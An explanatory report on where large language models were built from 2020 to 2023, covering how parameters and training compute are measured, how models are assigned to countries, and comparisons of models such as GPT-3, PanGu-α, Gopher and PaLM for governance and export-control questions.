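# Where large language models were built between 2020 and 2023, and what it means for governance and access to computing power

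## How is a language model's size measured, and how is it assigned to a country?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI published a description of GPT-3, a model about ten times the size of any comparable one before it. Over the next three years, companies and state-backed laboratories in China, South Korea, Israel and Germany built models of similar or larger stated size, but most of the leading work stayed in the United States. The extent of the American lead affects what export controls on chips can achieve and how many governments an international agreement would need.

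Comparing countries by the large language models they build requires a convention for measuring a model's size and another for assigning it to a country. People who count these models disagree about both, and the choice of convention can change the ranking.

### Tokens and parameters

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that turns an input into an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

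Developers count training text in tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports using 16.2 billion words of web text, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. That ratio depends on the vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in that paper and 256,000 in *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a Google model of the same name. The same text produces a different number of tokens under each vocabulary, so token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable, and even less so when the developers work in different languages.

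The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model's arithmetic. They start out more or less random. Training software feeds in text and compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next. It then works out how a small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats the process over billions of tokens. The finished parameters, also called weights, are for practical purposes the model, because anyone with the file that contains them and enough hardware can run it. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

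### Why training takes thousands of chips

A model of GPT-3's size does not fit in the memory of one AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic such models require. Nvidia's A100, new in 2020, had at most 80 gigabytes of memory, while GPT-3's parameters alone fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training needs several times that, because the software also keeps running records for each parameter. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, found that the saved state of a trillion-parameter model took up 13.8 terabytes, nearly 14 bytes per parameter. One chip would also be too slow. They estimated that training GPT-3 would take about 288 years on a single V100, the older Nvidia chip that OpenAI used, and 34 days on 1,024 A100s.

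Engineers spread the work in several ways at once:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. The groups regularly pool their corrections.
- **Pipeline parallelism** places successive layers of the network on different chips, which pass results down the line.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits the arithmetic inside a single layer.

Pipeline, data and tensor parallelism each have a limit. Chips in a pipeline stand idle while it fills and drains. With p stages and m small batches of text, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful time, or about 11% for eight stages and 64 batches. Data parallelism stops helping once there are as many copies of the model as text sequences in a batch. For GPT-3 that limit was 1,536, yet OpenAI used roughly 10,000 chips, according to Narayanan and colleagues. Tensor parallelism needs so much traffic between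 chips that it works best among the eight inside one server.

Buying ten thousand accelerators is not enough to train a large model. Training also requires links between the chips and software to schedule them. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for the links, training GPT-3 on part of a high-bandwidth cluster that Microsoft provided.

### Why GPT-3 persuaded others

Before 2020, the usual way to get good results from a language model was fine-tuning, a second round of training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether size alone could replace fine-tuning. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. They gave the models each task as text, with an instruction and sometimes a few dozen solved examples, without updating the parameters.

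The largest GPT-3 model did well on some tests and poorly on others. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with examples. The best earlier system, which was fine-tuned and could search a store of documents, scored 68.0%. On Natural Questions, which tests finer detail from Wikipedia, GPT-3 scored 29.9% and that system scored 44.5%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 86.4%. A bug had let parts of some tests into the training text, and OpenAI judged a second training run too expensive. But GPT-3 still scored 86.0% on the LAMBADA passages with no overlap, so the leak does not explain the gain.

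The trend mattered more than any single score to anyone deciding whether to spend money on a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computation grow. Doubling the parameters reduces the error by about 5%, provided nothing else limits the model. This gain is small but predictable, and Brown and colleagues showed that the curve continued, with only a slight bend, over another hundredfold increase in computation. Critics had recently argued that more hardware and data was "not the path forward", citing a doubling in model size that had improved the score on the LAMBADA test by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3's result on the same test weakened their argument.

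*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records an expert discussion of GPT-3. Participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from scale, and several expected much larger models to keep improving. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that the ability to pick up a task from a few examples was mostly absent in GPT-2, a model over 100 times smaller. OpenAI published much of how it built GPT-3, including the number of layers, the batch sizes and the mix of text, but did not release the weights. A rival could therefore copy the method but had to pay for its own training run.

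### Counting the computation

The size of that bill depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.) A simple approximation covers most models of the period:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

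The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find the corrections takes about twice as many, which adds four. For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 because they start from the unrounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters. The formula leaves out the comparison of each token with those before it, which they say is usually under 10% of the total.

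Researchers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the most widely used database of AI models, applies both methods to Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23.

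The two methods do not always agree as closely. The 34-day estimate for GPT-3 implies about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third more than the formula gives, because Narayanan and colleagues assumed software that saves memory by doing part of the calculation twice. The European Commission needs such figures to apply the EU's AI Act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers leave out this repeated work, offer both methods, and accept an error of 30%.

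Outsiders' estimates have much wider margins of error. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it expects the true value to lie within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten and "speculative" within a factor of thirty. Where a developer has published little, a 50% difference between the estimates for two models is almost meaningless.

Epoch AI calls any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP large-scale. GPT-3 used about three times that much. The EU uses the same threshold as one sign that a model is "general-purpose" and falls under the AI Act. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that reaching this threshold cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late-2023 cloud prices. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released, so the threshold for that label changes over time.

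A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. One of the European Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about two-fifths of GPT-3's total, though it had less than 1/290 as many parameters. The models of 2020 and 2021 mostly had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on, a practice that research at DeepMind changed in 2022.

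### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network that selects a few of them for each token. The model does not use the other experts in that layer for that token.

Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), about 13 billion parameters are active for each token, while *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) puts the total at 47 billion. The six unused experts account for the difference of 34 billion, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters across all layers, and the parameters that every token uses total about 1.7 billion. Processing a token takes about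 as much computation as in a dense model of 13 billion parameters, but the hardware must still hold all 47 billion in memory. The formula for training compute also applies to Mixtral if the active parameters are used instead of the total.

The gap was much wider in Google's models of 2021. The figures for the two in the table come from Du and colleagues.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used |
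|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| GLaM | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% |
| Switch-C | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% |

Switch-C, a mixture-of-experts model, has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a hundredth as many for each token. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus 2021) openly describes the design as having "an outrageous number of parameters" with a constant amount of computation. News reports that ranked models by size were often less clear about this, and a parameter count in the trillions from these years is hard to interpret without knowing the model's design. Mixture-of-experts models can still perform well. GLaM needed about half of GPT-3's computation per token and beat it on average across 29 tests.

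Parameter counts were still the common public measure of model size in 2023. They have since become much less useful because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish them for their largest models. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while training compute, which outsiders can estimate, has kept rising.

### Who can use a model

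A country can use a language model without having built one. Holding the weights gives the most freedom. The holder can run the model on its own machines and train it further, and the developer cannot take the weights back, though a licence may limit their lawful use. With API access, users send text over the internet to the developer's servers and receive the output. The developer can raise the price, change the model or cut off a customer, and so can a government with authority over the developer. Some companies offer only a website or an app, which leaves users at least as dependent on the developer. When a developer gives no access, outsiders have only the published description, if there is one.

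Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was the first model above 10^23 FLOP with downloadable weights, two years after the GPT-3 paper. By spring 2024, Rahman and colleagues had counted 81 models above that threshold, 38 of them downloadable, but the largest downloadable model, Falcon-180B from the United Arab Emirates, was trained with about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4. API access is now the most common arrangement for notable new models, accounting for 45 of 95 in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count.

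### Which country a model belongs to

There are at least four ways to assign a model to a country: by the developer's headquarters, the parent company's country, the authors' institutions, or the location of the chips used to train it. All four give the same answer for a firm that works, raises money and rents its computers in one country, but not for other firms. The main sources use different methods.

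Stanford HAI credits a country with a model if at least one author of the paper belongs to an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. Epoch AI, whose data Stanford uses, records the developing organisation's country or countries and separately labels organisations that span borders "multinational". Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) also draws on Epoch AI, but describes a system's country as the location of the primary organisation with which the authors are affiliated.

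DeepMind shows how much the choice of rule can change a country's count. The laboratory is based in London, and Google bought it in 2014. Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI count its models as British until April 2023, when Google merged the laboratory with its own research team, Google Brain, and as multinational after that. In their spring 2024 count, the United Kingdom had six large-scale models, all from DeepMind. A rule based on ownership would have moved all six to the United States and left Britain with none. Stanford's author rule could credit a single paper to both countries if its authors worked in both.

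Assigning a model to the country where its chips are located would be the most useful rule for judging export controls, which govern where hardware may go. It is also the hardest rule to apply. Even the GPT-3 paper, which is detailed by later standards, gives the type of chip and the supplier of the cluster but not where the cluster was.

This report assigns each model to one country, the one where its main developer had its headquarters at the time of release. Anyone can check this assignment, and a later merger does not change it. Gopher, which DeepMind published in 2021, therefore counts as British. Deciding who the main developer is still takes some judgement. Gemini, launched in December 2023, came largely from Google DeepMind, the merged laboratory in London and California, but it counts as American because Google released it as its own product under its own name. The assignment does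 not show foreign ownership or the use of rented foreign chips, so these need separate mention wherever a developer depended on them.

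## Which firms built the largest models between 2020 and 2023?

The table lists the main large language models of 2020 to 2023 in order of publication (the first paper or public announcement). The parameter counts are the developers' own. The last column shows what access outsiders had at publication or soon after.

| Published | Model | Developer | Country | Parameters | Design | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
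| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | United States | 175 billion | Dense | API |
| Apr 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | China | 207 billion | Dense | Undecided at publication |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | 204 billion (82 billion in the paper) | Dense | API |
| Jun 2021 | WuDao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | China | 1.75 trillion | Mixture-of-experts | Online platform for the WuDao family |
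| Aug 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | 178 billion | Dense | API |
| Oct 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | 245 billion | Dense | API, on application |
| Oct 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | United States | 530 billion | Dense | None |
| Dec 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | United Kingdom | 280 billion | Dense | None |
| Dec 2021 | EXAONE | LG AI Research | South Korea | 300 billion | Not documented | LG companies and partners |
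| Dec 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu with Peng Cheng Lab | China | 260 billion | Dense | Baidu's online platform |
| Mar 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | United Kingdom | 70 billion | Dense | None |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google | United States | 540 billion | Dense | None until 2023 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | United States | 175 billion | Dense | Weights, on application |
| Jun 2022 | YaLM-100B | Yandex | Russia | 100 billion | Dense | Weights |
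| Jul 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | France | 176 billion | Dense | Weights |
| Aug 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University with Zhipu AI | China | 130 billion | Dense | Weights, on application |
| 2022 | Luminous (largest version) | Aleph Alpha | Germany | about 70 billion | Dense | API |
| Feb 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | United States | 65 billion | Dense | Weights, on application |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | United States | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | API and ChatGPT |
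| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | United States | 70 billion | Dense | Weights |
| Sep 2023 | Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | 180 billion | Dense | Weights |
| Sep 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | France | 7 billion | Dense | Weights |
| Oct 2023 | ERNIE 4.0 | Baidu | China | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | API and chatbot |
| Nov 2023 | Yi-34B | 01.AI | China | 34 billion | Dense | Weights |
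| Nov 2023 | DeepSeek LLM | DeepSeek | China | 67 billion | Dense | Weights |
| Nov 2023 | Qwen-72B | Alibaba | China | 72 billion | Dense | Weights |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Google | United States | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None until 2024 |

The table is a selection, so the number of rows per country does not measure national output. Rahman and colleagues found two models from 2020 trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, 21 from 2022 and 42 from 2023.

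### How firm the stated sizes are

There is little evidence for some of the model sizes announced in 2021. Naver announced HyperCLOVA with 204 billion parameters, but the paper that followed in September, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), reports its main results for a version with 82 billion. LG announced EXAONE, with 300 billion parameters, without a technical paper.

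WuDao 2.0 has the weakest claim to be among the largest models. English-language news reports called it the largest language model ever trained, but Ding and Xiao (2023), who surveyed 26 Chinese models in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, found no paper that clearly describes a model with the reported 1.75 trillion parameters. The name covered a family of separate models, including an image generator. The family's language model came in a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 198 billion.

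The table omits other Chinese mixture-of-experts models with even more parameters because they were experimental. Alibaba's M6-10T, from October 2021, had 10 trillion parameters, but by Ding and Xiao's figures, training it took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

BLOOM is hard to assign to a country, but France fits better than the United States. BigScience, the open collaboration that built it, began with a grant of computing time from the French state, and its founding members were Hugging Face and French language researchers. However, BigScience had no headquarters, and Hugging Face, the company at its centre, is based in New York.

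### 2020 and 2021: GPT-3 and its first rivals

The largest dense model before GPT-3 was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters. OpenAI opened API access to GPT-3 for selected users in June 2020. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in September 2020 it took an exclusive licence to the model itself, so everyone else had to use the API or build their own model.

Huawei was the first company outside the United States to publish a dense model larger than GPT-3. PanGu-α appeared in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3, and Huawei trained it on 2,048 of its own Ascend 910 chips. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for building the model: OpenAI offered only limited access to GPT-3, and GPT-3's training text was mainly English. Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021.

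By stated size, GPT-3 had two larger foreign rivals within a year, but the evidence that they matched its ability is poor. Zeng and colleagues ran their broad set of few-example tests only on the versions of Huawei's model with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Huawei stopped training the largest version early. Naver's paper covers the smaller version of HyperCLOVA.

The Chinese model PanGu-α passed GPT-3's size within a year of GPT-3's release. Ding and Xiao write that Yuan 1.0 did too, but their own table shows that Inspur published it in October 2021, more than 16 months after GPT-3. Between PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0, AI21 Labs of Tel Aviv released Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which had just 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and WuDao 2.0 were all larger than Jumbo.

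American companies regained the lead in size that October, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG one day after Yuan 1.0 appeared. It was a dense model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) report in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* that the companies used Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer with 560 servers of eight A100 chips each. Each copy of the model took up 280 chips, with each layer split across the eight chips of one server and the layers divided among 35 servers. Training used 2,240 chips, enough for eight copies working in parallel.

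Adding servers brought diminishing returns. In Smith and colleagues' speed tests, a training step took 60.1 seconds on 280 servers and 44.4 seconds on 420. Using 50% more servers cut the time by 26%, while perfect scaling would have cut it by 33%.

### Training dates and publication dates

DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, after seven other models in the table. But *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) dates the model itself to December 2020, only a month after DeepMind collected the web text for it. In order of training, Gopher probably comes second, about four months ahead of PanGu-α. DeepMind had a model 60% larger than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3.

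*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by the American research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how much earlier each model's paper could have appeared if the developer had prepared it for publication as fast as possible. The estimates are four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher. Both developers seem to have held back publication partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

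These estimates change the time gaps between developers. The GPT-3 and Gopher papers came out 19 months apart, but the gap would have been about 14 months without the delays. PanGu-α came out 11 months after GPT-3, and that gap grows to about 15 months if OpenAI could have published in January 2020 and Huawei did not wait. Publication dates therefore make the followers of 2021 look closer to the leaders than they were. The correction is rough because most developers have not said when they finished training.

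For some later models the dates are clearer:

- **OPT-175B.** Meta's training text included news up to 28 September 2021, and the run took about two months. Meta published the model in May 2022, so the wait was at most about five months.
- **BLOOM.** BigScience released the weights within days of finishing the run in July 2022. The main paper followed in November.
- **GPT-4.** OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and published in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and further adjustment.

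GPT-4's training date matters most for comparisons between countries. OpenAI had already finished training the model in the month that Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, which developers elsewhere were comparing with GPT-3.

Gopher also shows how quickly a well-equipped laboratory could follow GPT-3 once it chose to. Rethink Priorities concludes that DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and chips before GPT-3 appeared, but were not convinced that such a model would be useful enough to justify the cost.

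DeepMind trained Gopher on 4,096 TPU v3 chips, AI accelerators that Google designs for its own data centres. Training took 920 hours at a Google data centre in the US state of Georgia. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks for which Rae and colleagues had comparable results. Its gains were largest in reading comprehension and fact-checking and smaller in mathematics and logic. On Natural Questions, one of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, it scored 28.2% against GPT-3's 29.9%, despite having 105 billion more parameters.

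### 2022: the lead widens and the first weights appear

American and British laboratories took a clear lead in the spring of 2022 with two models. DeepMind's Chinchilla, published in March, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but performed better because DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text. Google's PaLM followed on 4 April with 540 billion parameters, the largest disclosed count for any dense model in the table. According to Ding and Xiao, Chinchilla slowed the race for larger parameter counts.

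Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two linked groups, the largest TPU-based training system up to that time, according to *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022). PaLM beat the earlier large models, including GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English-language tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 58% after seeing eight worked examples, while children aged nine to twelve solve about 60%. The previous best score by a model was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that was trained further on 7,500 such problems and could use a calculator.

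These results come from Google's own announcement, but tests by Meta, a competitor, had similar results. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Meta's model, reports that PaLM generally performed better than the other models, even after allowing for its size. The researchers suspected that PaLM's training data was the main reason.

OPT-175B was an attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Meta trained it on 992 A100 chips, about a tenth as many as OpenAI had used, though each was much faster than OpenAI's V100s. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and engineers swapped out more than 100 servers. When given no worked examples, the model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard tests and did worse on three. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3. Better chips explain much of the difference,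 and published methods and free software made the work easier.

When Meta published OPT, every other model above 100 billion parameters was available only inside the company that built it or through a paid API, according to Zhang and colleagues. Meta let anyone download the versions of OPT with up to 66 billion parameters. To download the full model, OPT-175B, people had to apply to Meta for approval, and they could use it only for non-commercial research.

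Yandex removed that condition in June 2022, when it released YaLM-100B for anyone to download and use, including commercially. BLOOM followed in July under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. Rethink Priorities knew of only two GPT-3-like models that anyone could download by September 2022, BLOOM and GLM-130B. That list omits YaLM-100B, and it probably should not include GLM-130B, because Rethink Priorities elsewhere says that model required approval, and Ding and Xiao had to state their background and intended use when they applied for access.

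After GPT-3 appeared, it took 23 months for outside researchers to get the weights of a model its size, and about two more months for the weights of such a model to be available to everyone.

### 2023: GPT-4 and the downloadable models

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to ChatGPT subscribers and, through a waiting list, to API customers. Microsoft had already built it into its Bing search engine. The technical report gave test results but no parameter count, hardware, training compute or description of the data, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding them. A few months earlier, Rethink Priorities had estimated a 70% probability that the three leading developers would become more secretive about language models. Google published no parameter count for Gemini Ultra in December, and Baidu published none for ERNIE 4.0. The table therefore has no parameter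 counts for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which Rahman and colleagues estimate took more computation to train than any other model they could assess from these years.

In February 2023 Meta published LLaMA, in four sizes up to 65 billion parameters, which it had trained on 2,048 A100 chips. Meta followed the Chinchilla approach of using fewer parameters and more text, and reported that even the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests. It again offered the weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could no longer control who had them.

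Other people began to build on LLaMA almost at once. In April, for example, volunteers released OpenAssistant, a chatbot they made by training a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA on conversations they had written themselves. They did not have to pay for LLaMA's original training run. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists OpenAssistant's developer as "various open source contributors". In July Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed commercial use by all but the largest companies.

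By the end of 2023, downloadable models came from several countries. Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi, was the largest. Mistral 7B, from Paris, was one of the smallest, but it beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in Mistral AI's own tests. In November, three Chinese companies released Yi-34B, DeepSeek LLM and Qwen-72B. Rahman and colleagues had found 38 large-scale downloadable models by spring 2024, and they attribute 12 of them to Chinese organisations.

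The 2023 models are mostly smaller than those of 2021, which reflects the change in training method.

### Why the American developers released their models differently

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for offering access this way instead of releasing the model's weights: income from customers would pay for further research, few customers could run so large a model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. The first and third reasons depend on keeping the weights private. They also suited a company with no other large source of income.

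Google built one of the largest models, PaLM, and had its own chips. In their announcement of PaLM, Narang and Chowdhery discuss the risks of models trained on web text, but they don't offer outsiders access or explain why not. Part of the reason was probably commercial, since Google earned most of its money from search advertising and could use the model in its own products without selling it. Google's later conduct fits this explanation. By March 2023, after ChatGPT became a success in the winter of 2022, Google was offering outside developers an API for PaLM.

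Rae and colleagues name DeepMind's own researchers as the intended users of Gopher, the company's language model, and rule out a public release. They advise against building applications on the model without further work on safety and fairness.

Microsoft and Nvidia kept the weights of Megatron-Turing NLG but published the software used to train it, DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM. Smith and colleagues describe the training system in the first part of their paper, and say that Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer, and Microsoft's cloud clusters can train models with trillions of parameters. Nvidia sells the chips for such machines and Microsoft rents them out, so both gain when other companies train large models. The model was probably most useful to them as a demonstration of their training systems. Microsoft also had a licence to GPT-3, so it had less need for a second model to sell.

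Meta presented OPT-175B as a service to research. Zhang and colleagues argued that outsiders could not study bias, toxicity or errors in a model available only through an API, and that a wider community should help decide what counts as harm. They also argued on environmental grounds that sharing one model would spare others from repeating the work. They estimated that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with published estimates of 380 tonnes for Gopher and 500 for GPT-3.

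In Meta's own tests, OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or PaLM. Meta left this uncorrected because it aimed to reproduce GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues called the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and restricted the licence accordingly. Fourteen months later Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2, so the research argument cannot fully explain why Meta released its models. Meta sold advertising and had no API business to protect, so it stood to lose much less revenue than OpenAI by giving a model away.

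### What other countries contributed

Countries other than the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and Germany also built large models. Rahman and colleagues traced the 81 large-scale models they studied to 18 countries. Of the countries outside the main group, five matter most for this period.

**The United Kingdom** had DeepMind, whose Gopher and Chinchilla were among the strongest models of their time. Judged only by the ability of its models, the country ranked above South Korea, Israel and Germany. But DeepMind depended on its American parent company for money and chips, and it trained Gopher in the United States.

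**France** supplied public computing power for one large model and, from 2023, had its own developer, Mistral AI. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that ran on Jean Zay, a state-funded supercomputer near Paris. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered to take part, with the largest group from the United States, and several hundred contributed directly. They trained the model on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, while most large models of the time were trained mainly on English. Mistral's founders had gained experience at foreign companies. Arthur Mensch co-wrote the Gopher paper, and the other two had worked on LLaMA at Meta's Paris laboratory.

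Yandex, Russia's largest search company, built YaLM-100B, the first model with 100 billion parameters that anyone could download without approval. Yandex trained it on Russian and English text for 65 days, using 800 A100 chips. The company published the weights four months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Nvidia had already stopped selling to Russia.

**Canada** had Cohere, a Toronto company co-founded by Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer, the network design that all these models use. Cohere opened its API to the public in 2021 and trained its models on Google's chips. Its largest model in 2022 had about 52 billion parameters. That was less than a third of GPT-3's count but not far below Luminous's, so there is little reason to include Germany for Luminous and leave Canada out.

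**The United Arab Emirates** began building large models late and spent heavily on them. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, more than eleven times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3. The institute rented up to 4,096 A100 chips from Amazon's cloud service for the training.

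## How do the models compare by training compute?

Leaving out Alibaba's experimental mixture-of-experts designs, eight of the main 2021 models from outside the United States had more parameters than GPT-3. Published figures show clearly more training compute than GPT-3 for only one of them, DeepMind's Gopher. Jurassic-1 Jumbo used about as much as GPT-3, while Yuan 1.0 and PanGu-α used less. Developers disclosed too little about WuDao 2.0, EXAONE, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and the 204-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA to calculate their training compute.

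The table ranks models by training compute. Figures marked "reported" come from the developer's own researchers, and those marked "estimate" were calculated for this report, usually as six operations per parameter per token. Empty cells mean no usable token count is available.

| Model | Country | Parameters | Tokens seen in training | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
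| PaLM | United States | 540 billion | about 0.8 trillion (estimate) | 2.5 × 10^24 (reported) | 8.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | United States | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 (estimate) | 2.7 |
| Chinchilla | United Kingdom | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 (estimate) | 1.9 |
| Gopher | United Kingdom | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.8 × 10^23 (reported) | 1.8 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Israel | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 (estimate) | 1.0 |
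| GPT-3 | United States | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 (reported) | 1 |
| GLM-130B | China | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 (estimate) | 1.0 |
| Yuan 1.0 | China | 245 billion | 180 billion | 2.65 × 10^23 (estimate) | 0.85 |
| HyperCLOVA (version in the paper) | South Korea | 82 billion | 150 billion, later 300 billion | 7.4 × 10^22, later 1.5 × 10^23 (estimates) | 0.24, later 0.47 |
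| PanGu-α | China | 207 billion | about 40 billion (second-hand) | 5.0 × 10^22 (estimate) | 0.16 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | China | 260 billion | | | |
| EXAONE | South Korea | 300 billion | | | |
| Luminous (largest version) | Germany | about 70 billion | | | |

Small differences in the table mean little, because estimates for the same model vary. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives Gopher's training compute as 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which is also the source of the PaLM figure, gives 5.46 × 10^23, and the simple formula gives 5.04 × 10^23. Since estimates vary this much even for a well-documented model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, GPT-3 and GLM-130B are effectively tied.

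The American lead looks much larger when measured by compute than by parameters. PaLM had about twice as many parameters as Yuan 1.0 but used more than nine times as much compute. The gap grew again with GPT-4, which used roughly sixty times as much compute as GPT-3. That figure is based on Falcon-180B, whose published figures imply 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve times GPT-3's total. Rahman and colleagues estimate that Falcon used about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4.

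### PanGu-α

PanGu-α falls furthest when compute replaces parameters. According to Ding and Xiao, Huawei's team stopped training the largest version after 40 billion tokens. The calculation is then:

**6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP**

Training PanGu-α took about a sixth as much compute as training GPT-3. PanGu-α had 18% more parameters, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than seven times as many tokens.

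The result depends on the token count, which Huawei's own paper seems to contradict. Its table of training settings lists 130,000 steps with 2,048 text sequences each and another 130,000 with 1,024, with every sequence 1,024 tokens long. That comes to 409 billion tokens, which would put PanGu-α well above GPT-3 in training compute. The step counts probably contain an extra zero, since removing it gives 40.9 billion tokens. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a rival model, supports the lower number. It gives a compute figure for PanGu-α that implies 41 to 43 billion tokens under the paper's own formula.

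Zeng and colleagues at Huawei also call their models "still under-trained" because the prediction error was still falling when training ended. The largest version did predict unseen text better than the 13-billion-parameter version, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.6 compared with 17.7.

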